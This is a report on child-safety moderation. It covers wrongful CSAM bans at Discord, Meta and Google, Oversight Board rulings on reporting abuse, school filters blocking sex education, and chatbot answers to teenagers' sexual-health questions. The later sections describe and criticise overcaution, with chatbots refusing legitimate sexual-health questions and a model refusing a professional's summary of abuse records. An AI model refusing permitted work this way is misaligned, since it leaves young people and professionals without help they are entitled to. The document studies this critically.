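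It is less certain that Discord's system mistook all these images for CSAM. The company referred only to "known harmful material". Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, attributes the CSAM label to one user, who said the company had permanently suspended the account over a Minecraft screenshot. Discord does use this kind of detection against CSAM, though. *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Discord, 2023) describes a model that compares the content of images, so the company can look for abuse images that are not on any list. The company wrote then that staff check everything except exact matches and that it permanently bans a user only after confirming a violation.

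The affected accounts made up about one in 24,000 of Discord's monthly users, which may be why the company took about two months to deal with the fault. Discord could have found it without waiting for complaints by counting, each day, the accounts that reviewers had cleared but the software still banned. That count should have been zero. Discord says it has now restored every affected account, although Windows Central reports that readers on X attached a note disputing this.

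### Meta's bans in 2025 and 2026

Many more people have complained about Meta, but the facts are harder to establish. In August 2025, the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that tens of thousands of people worldwide were complaining that Facebook and Instagram had banned them by mistake. More than 500 had contacted the BBC. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, though others had lost their accounts under rules on cybersecurity or account integrity.

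That June, Meta conceded that it had mistakenly banned some Facebook Groups, but it denied any wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It has also admitted mistakes in individual cases. It apologised by email to a former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, and told him he had done nothing wrong. According to TechRound, Diego Urbina was 19 when Meta accused him of breaking its child exploitation rules and rejected his appeal within minutes. After the American broadcaster ABC7 asked about his account and another user's, Meta reviewed both and said it had removed them in error.

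Users allege a much larger failure. More than 36,000 had signed a petition by the time of the BBC report, and many of them believe that Meta's AI bans people unfairly and then rejects their appeals. Meta did not comment on this to the BBC. The petition is evidence that many people are angry, but some signers may have broken the rules, and nobody outside Meta can check how many.

Ryan's case suggests that adding human reviewers wouldn't fully solve the problem. Meta banned him in May 2025 under its child exploitation policy. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and decided that Ryan had broken the policy. Meta restored the account at the end of July and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked about him, Meta banned him again on Instagram and, for the first time, on Facebook. His Facebook account came back two days later, but he was still locked out of Instagram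 and worried that the police would come to his door.

Meta rarely tells people which post caused their ban, so it is hard to know how many of these cases involve family photographs. A 21-year-old woman in Texas wondered whether she was banned over a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Linda O'Connor, a great-grandmother in Massachusetts, suspects a photograph of herself with her first great-grandchild, Boston 25 News reports. Both explanations are plausible, but Meta has not confirmed either.

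In some cases the pictures may have had no connection to the user. Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts in 2026 over alleged child exploitation material. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI is deleting accounts*, relays a New York Times report that hackers had taken over the accounts. A reviewer who looked only at the accounts' posts could not have found the mistake. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

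By July 2026, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking for explanations and human appeals. Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If this is true, going back to human moderators for every decision would make things worse. But Meta didn't say how many mistakes human staff make, so a 13% reduction could mean 87 mistakes instead of 100, or 87,000 instead of 100,000. The reduction also may not apply to child-safety decisions.

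### A developer and a research dataset

Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, lost access to his Google accounts over a file that did contain CSAM. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Russo had uploaded a collection of AI training images to Google Drive without knowing that it included abuse images. Academic papers had cited the dataset, and an academic file-sharing site distributed it. Russo reported it to a child safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he couldn't get into his accounts for months.

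Unlike the flags in the fathers' cases, Google's flag in Russo's case was correct, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped him. Google had to remove and report the images whatever he had intended, because the core prohibition makes no exception for research.

Google still had to decide what to do about Russo himself, which required different evidence. The file came from a recognised academic source, and Russo himself reported to a child safety organisation, both of which suggest he had the images by accident. Google could have kept the images blocked while restoring his email and other work. His case also shows why fewer suspensions need not mean weaker detection. Other people had been downloading the same dataset, and they benefited when Russo's discovery led to its removal.

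### Which remedies would work

Companies should require human review before a ban, except perhaps for exact matches with a well-checked list. Discord's intended procedure of pausing uploads during the review is a sensible model, because it stops a user from spreading more material and does little harm to an innocent user. The industry already accepts human review for reports to the authorities. Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* describes human reviewers confirming what classifiers flag before companies report it.

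Google's reviewers looked at Mark's photographs and agreed with the classifier. A reviewer who sees only the image can't tell that a nurse asked for it. The Houston detective cleared Cassio in one visit to the station by reading his messages with the paediatrician. When Google searches an account, it looks for further violations, so the search can make a suspect look worse but isn't designed to clear anyone.

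Asking the user for context would be better than letting reviewers read more of the user's messages, which would intrude further on people who have done nothing wrong. EFF already objects that Google employees went through Mark's whole collection of family photographs. A company could pause the account, tell the user that it has flagged an image of a child, and ask whether a doctor requested it. Specialist staff could then confirm the answer with the clinic. An offender could lie, but a claim about a named clinic is easy to check, and the image would stay blocked in the meantime.

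This wouldn't excuse the company from its duty to report apparent CSAM promptly, and in some cases the police may not want it to alert a suspect. When the company reports a picture, it can tell the police that the picture may be medical. That would help an investigator decide whether to begin with a phone call or a search warrant.

A company should normally restore a user's account after police clear them. There are fair objections to making this automatic, since police may close a case for lack of evidence and a company's rules may be stricter than the criminal law. Neither objection applies well to Mark's case, because the investigator had seen the contents of his account and found that no crime had occurred. After such a finding, Google could reasonably keep an account closed only if it named a specific rule the user had broken and gave the user a chance to respond.

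A company that still doesn't want someone as a customer can return the person's emails and photographs without the disputed files. It should also wait for the investigation to end before deleting anything. Mark's best hope of recovering his son's baby pictures was a copy of his account that the San Francisco police had kept on a thumb drive.

Appeals are the easiest remedy to improve because companies already have them. Users need to know roughly what was flagged, but Mark had to guess that Google meant the photographs of his son. Jasper writes that Google wants to give more detailed reasons without endangering children or interfering with investigations. Those risks limit what a company can disclose, but it could often tell a parent the date and general type of the flagged file without revealing how its detection works. A different reviewer should then decide the appeal and record why a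 doctor's letter or police report did or didn't change the outcome.

Contacting a journalist seems to work better than appealing to Meta. The company restored accounts after inquiries from the BBC, ABC7 and The New York Times, in some cases within hours. This suggests that Meta could have recognised these mistakes earlier if someone had looked properly, though it doesn't show that most bans are mistaken, because journalists probably choose the most convincing cases. Meta's own Oversight Board has "due process concerns" about its account bans, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026).

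People in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified outside body after a platform rejects their appeal. InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) explains that the platform usually pays most of the cost but doesn't have to follow the decision. The news aggregator Feedbagel's *Meta fails to respond to 98% of EU user ban appeals* relays one such body's complaint that Meta almost never replies when it raises cases of people who say they were wrongly banned. Regulators could require companies to answer every case and give reasons whenever they reject the outside body's view. They could also require companies to publish how many accounts they suspend for child-safety violations, how many of those users appeal, and how many get their accounts back.

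## Can survivors and journalists describe abuse without being removed?

Survivors and journalists who write about abuse often want the public to read their accounts, whereas a parent who photographs a rash wants only a doctor to see it. A platform therefore has to consider the child in the story as well as the person telling it. The details that make an account convincing can also humiliate or identify the child.

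Meta's Oversight Board addressed this conflict in three decisions. The Board is a separate body that reviews how Meta treats particular posts. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on each post but can decline its wider recommendations. Meta referred all three cases itself, and none of the users who posted the material sent the Board a statement.

### A post about two Swedish court cases

The Oversight Board's *Swedish journalist reporting sexual violence against minors* concerns a Facebook post from August 2019. The writer described the rapes of two unnamed children, gave their ages and the attackers' sentences, and argued that Swedish courts were too lenient. Comments under the post cited court reference numbers and local news reports. The post was viewed about two million times.

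Meta's automated review left the post up in 2019, after a user reported it for bullying. Two years later, Meta sent the post to a human reviewer because of its classifier score combined with its recent views, and the reviewer decided that it broke the policy on child sexual exploitation. Meta removed it, gave the account a strike (a penalty mark) and barred the writer from posting for 30 days. When the writer appealed, Meta kept the post down but cancelled the strike because it accepted that the post was meant to raise awareness.

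The policy hadn't changed in substance over those two years, and Meta didn't tell the Board whether its classifier had changed. During 2021 Meta removed five posts from the same page under this policy, then restored three that it had removed by mistake. If the disputed post was one of the five, at least four of the removals were mistakes.

Meta objected to two lines, one describing the first victim's injuries and the other quoting a sexual remark the attacker made about the victim. Meta counts a description in words as a "depiction". It told the Board that it allows people to report on rape but not to depict it graphically, even in good faith. It explained that it couldn't tell where the risk of retraumatising victims begins and the benefit of raising awareness ends.

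The Oversight Board ordered Meta to restore the post because neither line sexualised a child. It found the description of the injuries precise and clinical. It reasoned that the attacker's remark did sexualise the victim, but that the writer was quoting it to condemn the crime, in language Swedish news outlets had already used to report the court testimony.

The clinical test is the easier one to apply because a reviewer can often judge it from the wording alone. A medical report or a court judgment can name an act and an injury explicitly without treating the child as an object of sexual interest.

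A reviewer must read the whole post to judge a quotation, because the writer's stated motive isn't enough. In the Swedish post, a brief quoted remark showed the attacker's attitude, and the surrounding text covered the victim's recovery, the criminal sentences and the case for reform. A long sexualised account would still break the core prohibition even if its author added a sentence of disapproval.

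Even a clinical account can harm a child if neighbours or classmates work out whom it describes. The Board calls this functional or "jigsaw" identification, where several facts that reveal little separately can together point to one person. The Swedish post named the municipality where the first crime took place and linked to press reports. The Board couldn't determine whether this made the victims easier to identify. Some members thought Meta should protect the child's privacy whenever there is doubt, especially because Facebook can spread a post widely.

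Nobody has to stay silent because of those members' caution. A writer can usually leave out the town and still make the same argument about sentencing. Leaving out the court reference is a bigger loss, because readers then can't check the story.

### A documentary that named murdered children

Identifying child victims was the central issue in the Oversight Board's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024). In January 2022, the Urdu service of the US-government-funded broadcaster Voice of America posted an 11-minute film about Javed Iqbal, who sexually abused and murdered about 100 children in Pakistan in the 1990s. Old newspaper clippings in the film showed victims' faces and names.

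Over the next 18 months, 67 users reported the film, and Meta's automated systems and outsourced reviewers found no violation. A separate system, which looks for posts likely to go viral, flagged it eight times. Meta's policy specialists removed it in August 2023, after about 21.8 million views, but did not give the broadcaster a strike.

Meta makes no exception for content that names or shows child victims in order to report on abuse or condemn it. It justified this by arguing that children are less able than adults to consent to being identified, and that identification exposes them to renewed trauma, discrimination and further violence. Meta's *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan* (2024) adds that the company errs towards removing images of victims even when the events are decades old, because of the risk to them and their families. But the children identified in the film were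 all dead, and the Oversight Board noted that Meta hadn't specified what harm it expected.

The whole Oversight Board agreed that the film broke Meta's rule and that the rule was justified. The majority thought Meta should have made an exception for news, because some 25 years had passed, none of the identified victims had survived, and the film was factual and unsensational. They also noted that child abuse remained common and underreported in Pakistan, where the authorities put pressure on independent media. The minority replied that the broadcaster could have told the same story without names or faces, and that a child's dignity doesn't diminish with time.

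In December 1999 the newspaper *Jang* published the names and photographs of 57 alleged victims, which alerted their families and caused a public outcry. Nothing else had done this, and although Iqbal reportedly mailed written confessions to the police, they didn't investigate seriously. By 2022 the families knew, and blurred clippings would have informed viewers just as well.

The minority was therefore right that the film didn't need the names and faces, but removing all 11 minutes was an excessive response to a few shots. As the Board suggested, Meta would do better to tell the broadcaster which images broke the rule, suspend the film for a set period and offer a tool for blurring faces. The broadcaster could then repost the film without exposing the children, which would also answer most of the minority's concerns.

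### Videos of teachers hitting children

The third decision, the Oversight Board's *Videos of Teachers Hitting Children* (2025), deals with non-sexual abuse. The core prohibition doesn't cover such videos, but Meta bans them under the same policy, no matter why users share them.

An Indian media organisation had posted a video of a teacher repeatedly hitting a boy who hadn't studied. A blur covered the boy's face except when he moved out from behind it, and the caption said a state official had called for accountability. The other video, from a French local news page, showed a teacher hitting a crying child, who fell to the ground. The page had blurred every face, but its caption gave the school, the neighbourhood and the date.

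Meta removed both. Its specialists reviewed the Indian video before removing it, while an automated system removed the French one without human review and gave the page two strikes, which Meta later withdrew. While preparing its submissions to the Board, Meta restored the French video with a warning screen. The parents' lawyer had shared the footage with local media, and Meta reasoned that the parents' consent reduced the privacy concerns. It kept the Indian video down because it had no evidence of consent, and because the school's location and the teacher's uncovered face could help local people identify the boy.

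A majority of the Oversight Board wanted both videos to stay up, with warning screens and a minimum viewing age of 18. They thought strangers would struggle to identify either child, and that both posts helped hold adults in positions of authority to account. The minority would have removed both videos, pointing to the clues to the children's identities that remained after blurring. They also argued that videos last so long online that it would be too late to limit the harm by the time these children could express a view.

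The majority also found Meta's rules inconsistent. Meta already allows videos of police officers or soldiers abusing children non-sexually, even when the child is identifiable. Teachers also have official power over children, so the Board saw a similar need for accountability. It proposed a stricter exception for abuse by adults, under which the child must not be identifiable from a name, a face or contextual clues.

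### The case for strict removal

UNICEF made the fullest argument for removal in *Videos of teachers hitting children* (2025), a comment to the Board. A video of abuse captures a moment of humiliation, and each new wave of sharing can bring back the trauma or lead to bullying. Blurring a face isn't enough, because contextual details such as a uniform or a place can still identify a child to the people whose opinion matters most to that child. Meta also can't check whether anyone gave informed consent, and a child who later regrets the publication can't withdraw it.

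UNICEF also rejects the idea that a public benefit can make up for this harm. It writes that children "must never be instrumentalised for broader social goals", and adds that publicising a common form of violence can make it seem normal. The research it cites for this is about campaigns to change social norms, so it is weaker evidence about news footage with a condemning caption.

Bilyana Petkova, an academic at the University of National and World Economy in Bulgaria, drew the opposite conclusion from the same principle. Petkova's *Submission before the Meta Oversight Board* (2025) argues that keeping the teachers' videos online serves both free expression and the best interests of the child.

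Much of the disagreement is about whether images achieve something that words can't. The Oversight Board reports that in South Asia and some other regions, circulating such footage has led to rescues, arrests and disciplinary action. It gives no numbers and doesn't establish whether sending the footage privately to the police would have worked as well. Experts the Board consulted said that written reporting and legal petitions can also bring change. But Iqbal's case shows that the authorities sometimes ignore a private warning until a newspaper publishes it.

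The Board's compromise is reasonable for footage in which a child is hard to identify, but parental consent should count for little. UNICEF is right that a parent may consent to something the child later regrets, and consent doesn't make the child any harder to identify.

Strict removal is harder to justify for written accounts. A writer can conceal a child's identity more thoroughly by leaving out facts than an editor can by blurring a video, and readers don't watch the child being hurt. But written detail can still distress survivors. The Board acknowledged in the Swedish case that some survivors may be less willing to speak out if they fear that graphic details of the attack will go viral. Meta cited experts and survivors' organisations, including the US group RAINN, on the risks of retraumatisation and harassment. These are good reasons to leave out unnecessary detail and to warn readers,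 but they don't justify removing a restrained account of a court case.

### Escalation-only exceptions and their cost

Meta's newsworthiness allowance lets its specialists keep up content that breaks a rule if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. The allowance is available only on escalation, so front-line reviewers can't apply it even when they recognise a serious news report. According to the Board's Pakistan decision, Meta recorded 69 allowances worldwide between June 2022 and June 2023. It used the allowance 32 times between June 2023 and June 2024. In the year before the Swedish decision, it applied the allowance six times to violations of the child sexual exploitation policy.

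A low count of exceptions could mean that few posts deserve one, or that deserving posts rarely reach anyone who can grant one. The cases suggest access is at least part of the problem. The Indian video reached specialists because the account belonged to a programme that gives some users extra review. The French page used a support channel for content creators, and the Pakistani documentary was spreading fast enough for Meta's viral-content system to detect it. A survivor with few followers is unlikely to have any of these routes.

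Letting only specialists apply the exception still makes sense for images of real children. A front-line reviewer in another country may be unable to judge, in the time available, whether a school badge and a street name would identify a child to local people. A wrong decision to publish is also hard to reverse, because other users can copy the video before Meta removes it.

Meta could keep that restriction and make specialists easier to reach. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public list updated on 7 August 2026, records that users can already claim an exception to the privacy rules in an appeal. Meta could offer the same option to people reporting on child abuse and send those appeals to trained staff.

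The list also shows that Meta has declined to make the process more predictable. In April 2022 it refused to publish criteria telling reviewers when to escalate possible public-interest content, and in August 2026 it declined to explain how it weighs the factors behind the newsworthiness allowance. Meta has done better in its rules on adults. In 2023 it accepted an escalation-only exception for footage of non-consensual sexual touching if the victim isn't identifiable and the footage contains no nudity, and it has since told front-line reviewers when to escalate such posts.

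A post can lose much of its audience even after a successful escalation. Under the exception the Oversight Board proposed, viewers would have to click through a warning screen, nobody under 18 could watch, and Meta wouldn't recommend the post to people who don't follow the account. The last restriction could greatly reduce views. The Swedish post had about 20 views for every follower of its page, and the Pakistani documentary had more than four. Some of these were repeat views, but both posts probably owed much of their reach to people who didn't follow the page.

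The effect of the warning screen is less certain. Meta has said that 95% of users don't click through one, but that figure comes from its work on misinformation. The Board also said that without a baseline for how many users would otherwise have opened the same posts, it couldn't tell how much a warning reduces the audience.

The age limit also prevents pupils from seeing a report about violence in schools, even though the report concerns them. But it keeps the footage from the victim's classmates, who are among the people most likely to recognise and mock the child. For a video, that protection is probably worth losing the younger audience. It is much less necessary for a clinical written report with no identifying details.

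Meta's published precision figures may not reveal these harms. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of enforcement actions that were correct at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, across all types of violation. The Pakistani documentary did break the rule as written, so a reviewer checking the removal against that rule would presumably have marked it correct. To measure the harm to journalism, a company also has to count the removed posts that broke a rule but deserved an exception.

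### What Meta did with the recommendations

Meta restored the posts that the Board told it to restore. It has been slower to change its written rules, as its August 2026 list shows:

| Case | Recommendation | Meta's first response | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish post | Define graphic depiction and sexualisation, and explain how reporting differs from exploitation | Agreed in full, April 2022 | In progress |
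| Swedish post | Consider a ban on identifying victims through contextual clues | Agreed in full, April 2022 | Complete |
| Pakistani documentary | List the exceptions in each policy, and explain why some don't apply | Assessing feasibility, July 2024 | Still assessing |
| Teachers' videos | Allow footage that condemns or reports abuse if the child isn't identifiable, on escalation only | Assessing feasibility, September 2025 | Still assessing |
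| Teachers' videos | Give no strikes where the user clearly meant to report or condemn abuse | Agreed in full, September 2025 | Complete |

Meta has not finished work on the recommendations that would tell users what they may post. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Describing Sexual Violence*, Meta promised to define graphic depiction and sexualisation by the end of 2022, including a distinction for legal, clinical and medical descriptions. More than three and a half years after that deadline, it still listed the work as in progress. Meta also said in the response that it permits reporting on child sexual exploitation but doesn't allow "graphic written descriptions". Without a definition of "graphic", a court reporter can't know how to describe an injury central to the verdict.

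The changes Meta completed required less of the company. Under its current policy, Meta may remove content containing "information that is likely to lead to the identification of the individual", even if the post gives no name or picture. This is a worthwhile protection for victims, and it gives Meta another ground for removal. Meta's *Videos of Teachers Hitting Children Bundle* (2025) explains that specialists could already withhold strikes when a user was raising awareness. The company added an example to its guidance to make this clearer.

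Meta was more open to change on the teachers' videos. It said it was considering an exception close to the one the Board proposed, with warning screens and age limits. For now, its policy prohibits videos and photographs of "non-sexual child abuse regardless of sharing intent", unless the imagery comes from art, cartoons, films or video games. Facebook therefore allows a film clip of an actor playing a beaten pupil, but a news page needs a rare exception to show a real beating. The difference makes sense as a way to protect real children's privacy, but much less so once an editor has made the child unrecognisable.

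Meta at least separates the decision about a post from the decision about its author. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that it removes content that endangers children "regardless of the context or the person's motivation for sharing it", but may spare the account if the intent wasn't malicious. Meta eventually withdrew or withheld the strikes in all three cases, but the Swedish writer had to appeal to get the penalty cancelled.

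In a 2026 ruling on videos of sexual harassment on public transport in India and Brazil, the Oversight Board again told Meta to expand its exceptions for awareness-raising and to give reviewers clearer guidance (*Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*).

### Survivors' own accounts

All three decisions concern posts about other people's abuse, so they can't show how often Meta removes what survivors write about themselves. Survivors did influence the Swedish decision. In November 2021 the Oversight Board held a discussion with seven organisations representing survivors of domestic and sexual violence. Participants distinguished clinical descriptions of rape from what the general public might merely find graphic. They also warned that some groups exploit survivors' stories to raise money, and stressed that survivors should decide what others publish about them.

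The principle that survivors should control their own stories supports removing the details of a girl's rape if a stranger publishes them, but leaving them up if she publishes them herself as an adult. A rule based only on the details will treat the two posts alike.

Meta's wording has blurred the difference between identifying a victim and identifying oneself as one. The rule, as the Board quoted it in 2024, prohibited content that "identifies or mocks alleged victims of sexual exploitation by name or image". Read literally, it could cover a woman of 40 who writes under her own name about abuse she suffered at nine. Meta justified the rule on the grounds that children are less able to consent, which doesn't apply to her. The rule should say explicitly that adult survivors may identify themselves, though they should still consider the privacy of any sibling or other victim they name.

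Meta's approach to adult victims offers a model. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* describes its services as an important place to discuss sexual violence. At the time of the Swedish decision, Meta allowed posts describing abuse from victims and from others who supported them or condemned the abuse, and placed these posts behind a warning screen. A similar provision would allow adults to describe childhood abuse in non-sexualised language, while reviewers would still remove any text that sexualised a child, whoever had written it.

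Teenage survivors are a harder case because the concern about consent applies to them. A distressed 15-year-old may post an account of abuse and regret it within a day. But removing it with a standard notice about child exploitation could feel like an accusation. A platform could instead limit who sees the post, explain that the writer has done nothing wrong, offer sources of help and make deletion easy. Staff would also need to consider whether the child is still in danger.

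### Abuse records and AI models

Lawyers, social workers and researchers also need to work with written accounts of abuse, and some will ask an AI model to summarise a witness statement or put the events in a case file in date order. These tasks are transformations: the user supplies the text and the model reworks it. The model can use the Board's distinction between clinical and sexualised language as a standard for its answer. It can state what a witness alleged, when it happened and what a doctor found, in the plain terms of a court judgment.

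The main arguments for strict removal are weaker for a summary that a lawyer reads in private. UNICEF is concerned that material spreads, stays online and reaches a child's classmates, which a private summary doesn't do unless someone publishes or leaks it. Privacy still matters, so the model can replace names with initials where the task allows, and an organisation should check how the AI company stores files before uploading any. This reasoning does not apply to abuse images.

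An exception that always requires escalation to specialist staff would be of little use to these professionals. A platform can hold a video while a specialist reviews it, but a social worker preparing for a hearing tomorrow needs an answer during the conversation. If no specialist is available to approve a summary, the model will refuse a legitimate request. For written records, the model therefore needs a test it can apply itself, such as whether its answer would sexualise the child.

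## How does sex education get blocked?

A system can block a puberty lesson for two unrelated reasons. It may misclassify a description of a 12-year-old's changing body as sexual content about a minor, which is a wrongful flag under the core prohibition. Or it may classify the lesson correctly and still withhold it because the person asking is 12.

The core prohibition concerns how material portrays children, so it applies regardless of who is reading. Age limits restrict what minors may read, but the same material is fine for adults, and parents, schools and governments disagree about the right age for it. Unlike the core prohibition, age limits can have exceptions, vary by country and loosen as a child grows up.

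A company that confuses age limits on sexual content with bans on sexualizing children may refuse a health teacher a lesson plan that it should withhold only from its youngest users. One way to tell the two rules apart is to imagine an adult making the same request. If the adult would get the lesson, the restriction is an age limit. Some sexual-health material breaks neither rule but is blocked under advertising policies, so blocked material is not always evidence that a company has confused the two.

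### Posts and advertisements

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2025 survey by the Center for Intimacy Justice, a US advocacy group. Of the 159 non-profits, content creators, sex educators and businesses it surveyed, 63% said Meta had removed their content and 55% said the same of TikTok, according to Thomas (2025), writing for EFF. Buckley (2025), also at EFF, reports that Google had rejected advertisements from 66%. Among sexual and reproductive health businesses, 84% had advertisements rejected by Meta, according to The Independent.

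These figures are shares of organisations, so a charity that lost one post in five years counts the same as one that loses a post every week. Organisations with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, and the group that ran the survey campaigns on the issue. The respondents included menopause businesses, as Context notes, so many of the blocked posts were unrelated to teaching young people.

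The survey is even weaker evidence about child-safety enforcement. In an earlier study of 60 businesses, the Center surveyed 42 and found that Facebook had suspended the entire accounts of half of them, at least temporarily. Marketing Brew (2022) reported that Facebook most often cited its policy on adult products and services when it declined their advertisements. Rejecting an advertisement for pelvic-floor physiotherapy under that policy is a mistake about vocabulary, like flagging a parent's question about a rash, but it doesn't show that a child-safety classifier was responsible.

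Sex educators can lose reach without having a post removed. Thomas describes a complaint from Kim Adamski, a sexual health educator whose Instagram account doesn't appear in search suggestions until the user types the full username. A teenager who only half remembers the name won't find it. Adamski has no removed post to appeal, and an outsider can't tell which rule, if any, caused the problem.

### School web filters

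The evidence on schools is better because it comes from the filters' own records. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) used public-records requests to audit what American school districts blocked. Sixteen of the 26 districts asked provided records, and their filters had logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month. That total includes advertisements and other parts of pages that pupils wouldn't have noticed.

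The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) reports that thirteen of the districts released the categories their filters used, and that eight of these had blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion". That count combines two subjects, and the main article says that only a handful of districts blocked sex-education sites. In Manatee County, Florida, the filter blocked these sites for teachers as well as students.

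The journalists began with the 15 districts that had banned the most books rather than a random sample, and those districts may well be stricter than average about websites. The records also don't distinguish pupils from staff or visitors, although the journalists checked what pupils could see in the districts they wrote about most. The audit is good evidence that this kind of blocking happens and of how it works, but it can't be used to estimate a national rate.

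School web filters can block much more than federal law requires. The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that want subsidised internet access to keep pupils from seeing obscene or harmful images, and a page of text about contraception contains no such images. But filtering companies sort websites into categories, and a district that blocks a category blocks everything in it. Securly, which filters the web for more than 20,000 schools, puts sexual-health and LGBTQ+ advocacy sites in a category called "sexual content", although the category excludes pornography.

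Securly told The Markup that the category helps schools avoid overblocking because they can allow its sites for suitable age groups. Seattle's schools do leave the category open. A separate category helps administrators who want to permit sex education, but it also lets others block the whole subject with a single setting, and the name "sexual content" makes that choice look more reasonable than it is.

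A district can also lose its subsidy for failing to filter pornography, but the law sets no penalty for filtering too much. Pupils can do little to correct overblocking, since ten of the 16 districts gave them no way to appeal and three more accepted requests only through teachers. Even where pupils can ask, a 14-year-old is unlikely to want a record of asking the school to unblock a page about sexually transmitted infections.

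Many pupils get around school filters by using their phones, but those without a phone or home internet can't, so the effect is uneven. In a 2023 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, 62% of teachers in high-poverty schools said filtering could make assignments harder to complete, compared with 50% in lower-poverty schools. KPBS (2025) reported that about 70% of both teachers and students said filters got in the way. These figures cover all schoolwork, so they measure the general annoyance of filters better than the loss of sex education.

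### Why the loss matters for child protection

Sex education helps children report abuse. A child who knows the ordinary names for body parts can tell a nurse or teacher what happened in words the adult will understand. Lessons on consent teach children that they may refuse unwanted touching, even by a relative, and that an adult who asks them to keep it secret is doing something wrong. Without these lessons, a child may not realise that there is anything to report.

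The main review of such lessons is *School-based education programmes for the prevention of child sexual abuse*, which Kerryann Walsh and colleagues published in 2015 for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical and social research. They combined 24 trials involving about 5,800 pupils. Children who took part knew more about abuse afterwards and behaved more protectively in staged tests, without becoming measurably more anxious. The reviewers rated this as moderate-quality evidence.

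The result for protective behaviour comes from only two small trials. Pupils in the programmes also seemed more likely to disclose abuse, but that finding became uncertain once the reviewers accounted for similarities between pupils in the same class. The trials did not establish that fewer children were later abused. They also tested whole programmes, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from naming body parts and how much from practising what to say to an adult.

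Blocking a web page is a smaller loss than cancelling a programme, and there is no direct evidence that blocking one puts a child in danger. But access can be justified without proof of a large effect, because the lessons appear to teach children useful things with few drawbacks, and a filter that blocks them protects nobody from being sexualised.

### What happens when young people ask a chatbot

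Recent studies of chatbots and sexual health mostly measure the quality of answers, not how often a model refuses. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* (2025), experts graded answers to 195 questions from callers to a Melbourne clinic's phone line. ChatGPT answered 64.8% correctly, and Alice, a chatbot tuned for this purpose, answered 85.2% correctly. The callers were members of the public, not specifically young people, and newer models may do better.

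*Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) tested a chatbot that answered in Nepali. It found that 62.1% of responses were accurate, but only 35.1% of conversations met every criterion, which included accuracy, relevance, safety and reasonable length. An accurate answer can still be too long or too incomplete to help, so a company that only counts refusals would miss much of what goes wrong.

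*Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot* (2026) is a qualitative study of teenagers' views on Roo, a specialised chatbot. Some participants praised ChatGPT's conversational style, but one warned that it sometimes "does literally just lie". Another wanted a chatbot as detailed as ChatGPT but trained only on trusted sources.

The best evidence on refusal comes from interviews with 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, reported in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed them chatbot answers to invented but realistic messages, and several thought a bare refusal could do harm. One said that a child who has always felt alone, finally asks for help and gets none will learn never to ask again. The study records expert judgement, not what happened to real children.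 It also can't show how common refusals are, because the researchers deliberately chose answers that differed from each other.

One of the invented users was a 14-year-old who mentioned a 33-year-old partner while asking for gift ideas. Practitioners criticised an answer that only suggested gifts, and one praised an answer that said the age difference was a concern. Another pointed out that a child who doesn't see the relationship as violent won't call a sexual assault helpline. A refusal would have avoided the subject, while the useful answer explained something about consent that the child apparently didn't know.

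### OpenAI's under-18 principles and age prediction

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage real-world support, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what they can expect.

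These can conflict when a 15-year-old asks how contraception works. Treating the user "like a teen" favours a straight answer, but a cautious model might refuse on safety grounds. The announcement lists higher-risk areas that call for extra care, including romantic or sexualised role play and graphic or explicit content. A plain explanation of contraception is neither, which supports answering. The Model Spec also has an exception for sex education.

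The exact wording of a restriction matters because people build and test filters from it. Fortune (2026) describes the teenage version of ChatGPT as blocking "romantic or sexual chats", which could include a question about consent. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* uses narrower wording, describing a reduction in "sexual, romantic, or violent roleplay". A filter based on the broader phrase would block many questions that the narrower one does not cover.

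To decide which users get these protections, OpenAI has since January 2026 used a model that estimates whether an account holder is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the user's stated age, the age of the account, usage patterns and the times of day the user is active. OpenAI's help page also lists the general topics the user discusses. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the protections. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company has placed anyone it judges to be under 18 in a separate experience since August 2026.

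If the system wrongly moves an adult into the teenage version, they keep their account and receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, then asks for a live selfie or a government ID, and in Italy may ask for both. OpenAI says that it never receives these and that Persona deletes them within seven days. Verification isn't available to every account. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* doesn't establish how often the error happens, but it collects complaints from adults who object to giving more personal details to correct the company's mistake.

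An age-prediction system might classify a health teacher as a pupil if the teacher spends the evening discussing puberty and homework. The teacher could prove their age, but shouldn't have to submit ID to get help with a lesson on periods.

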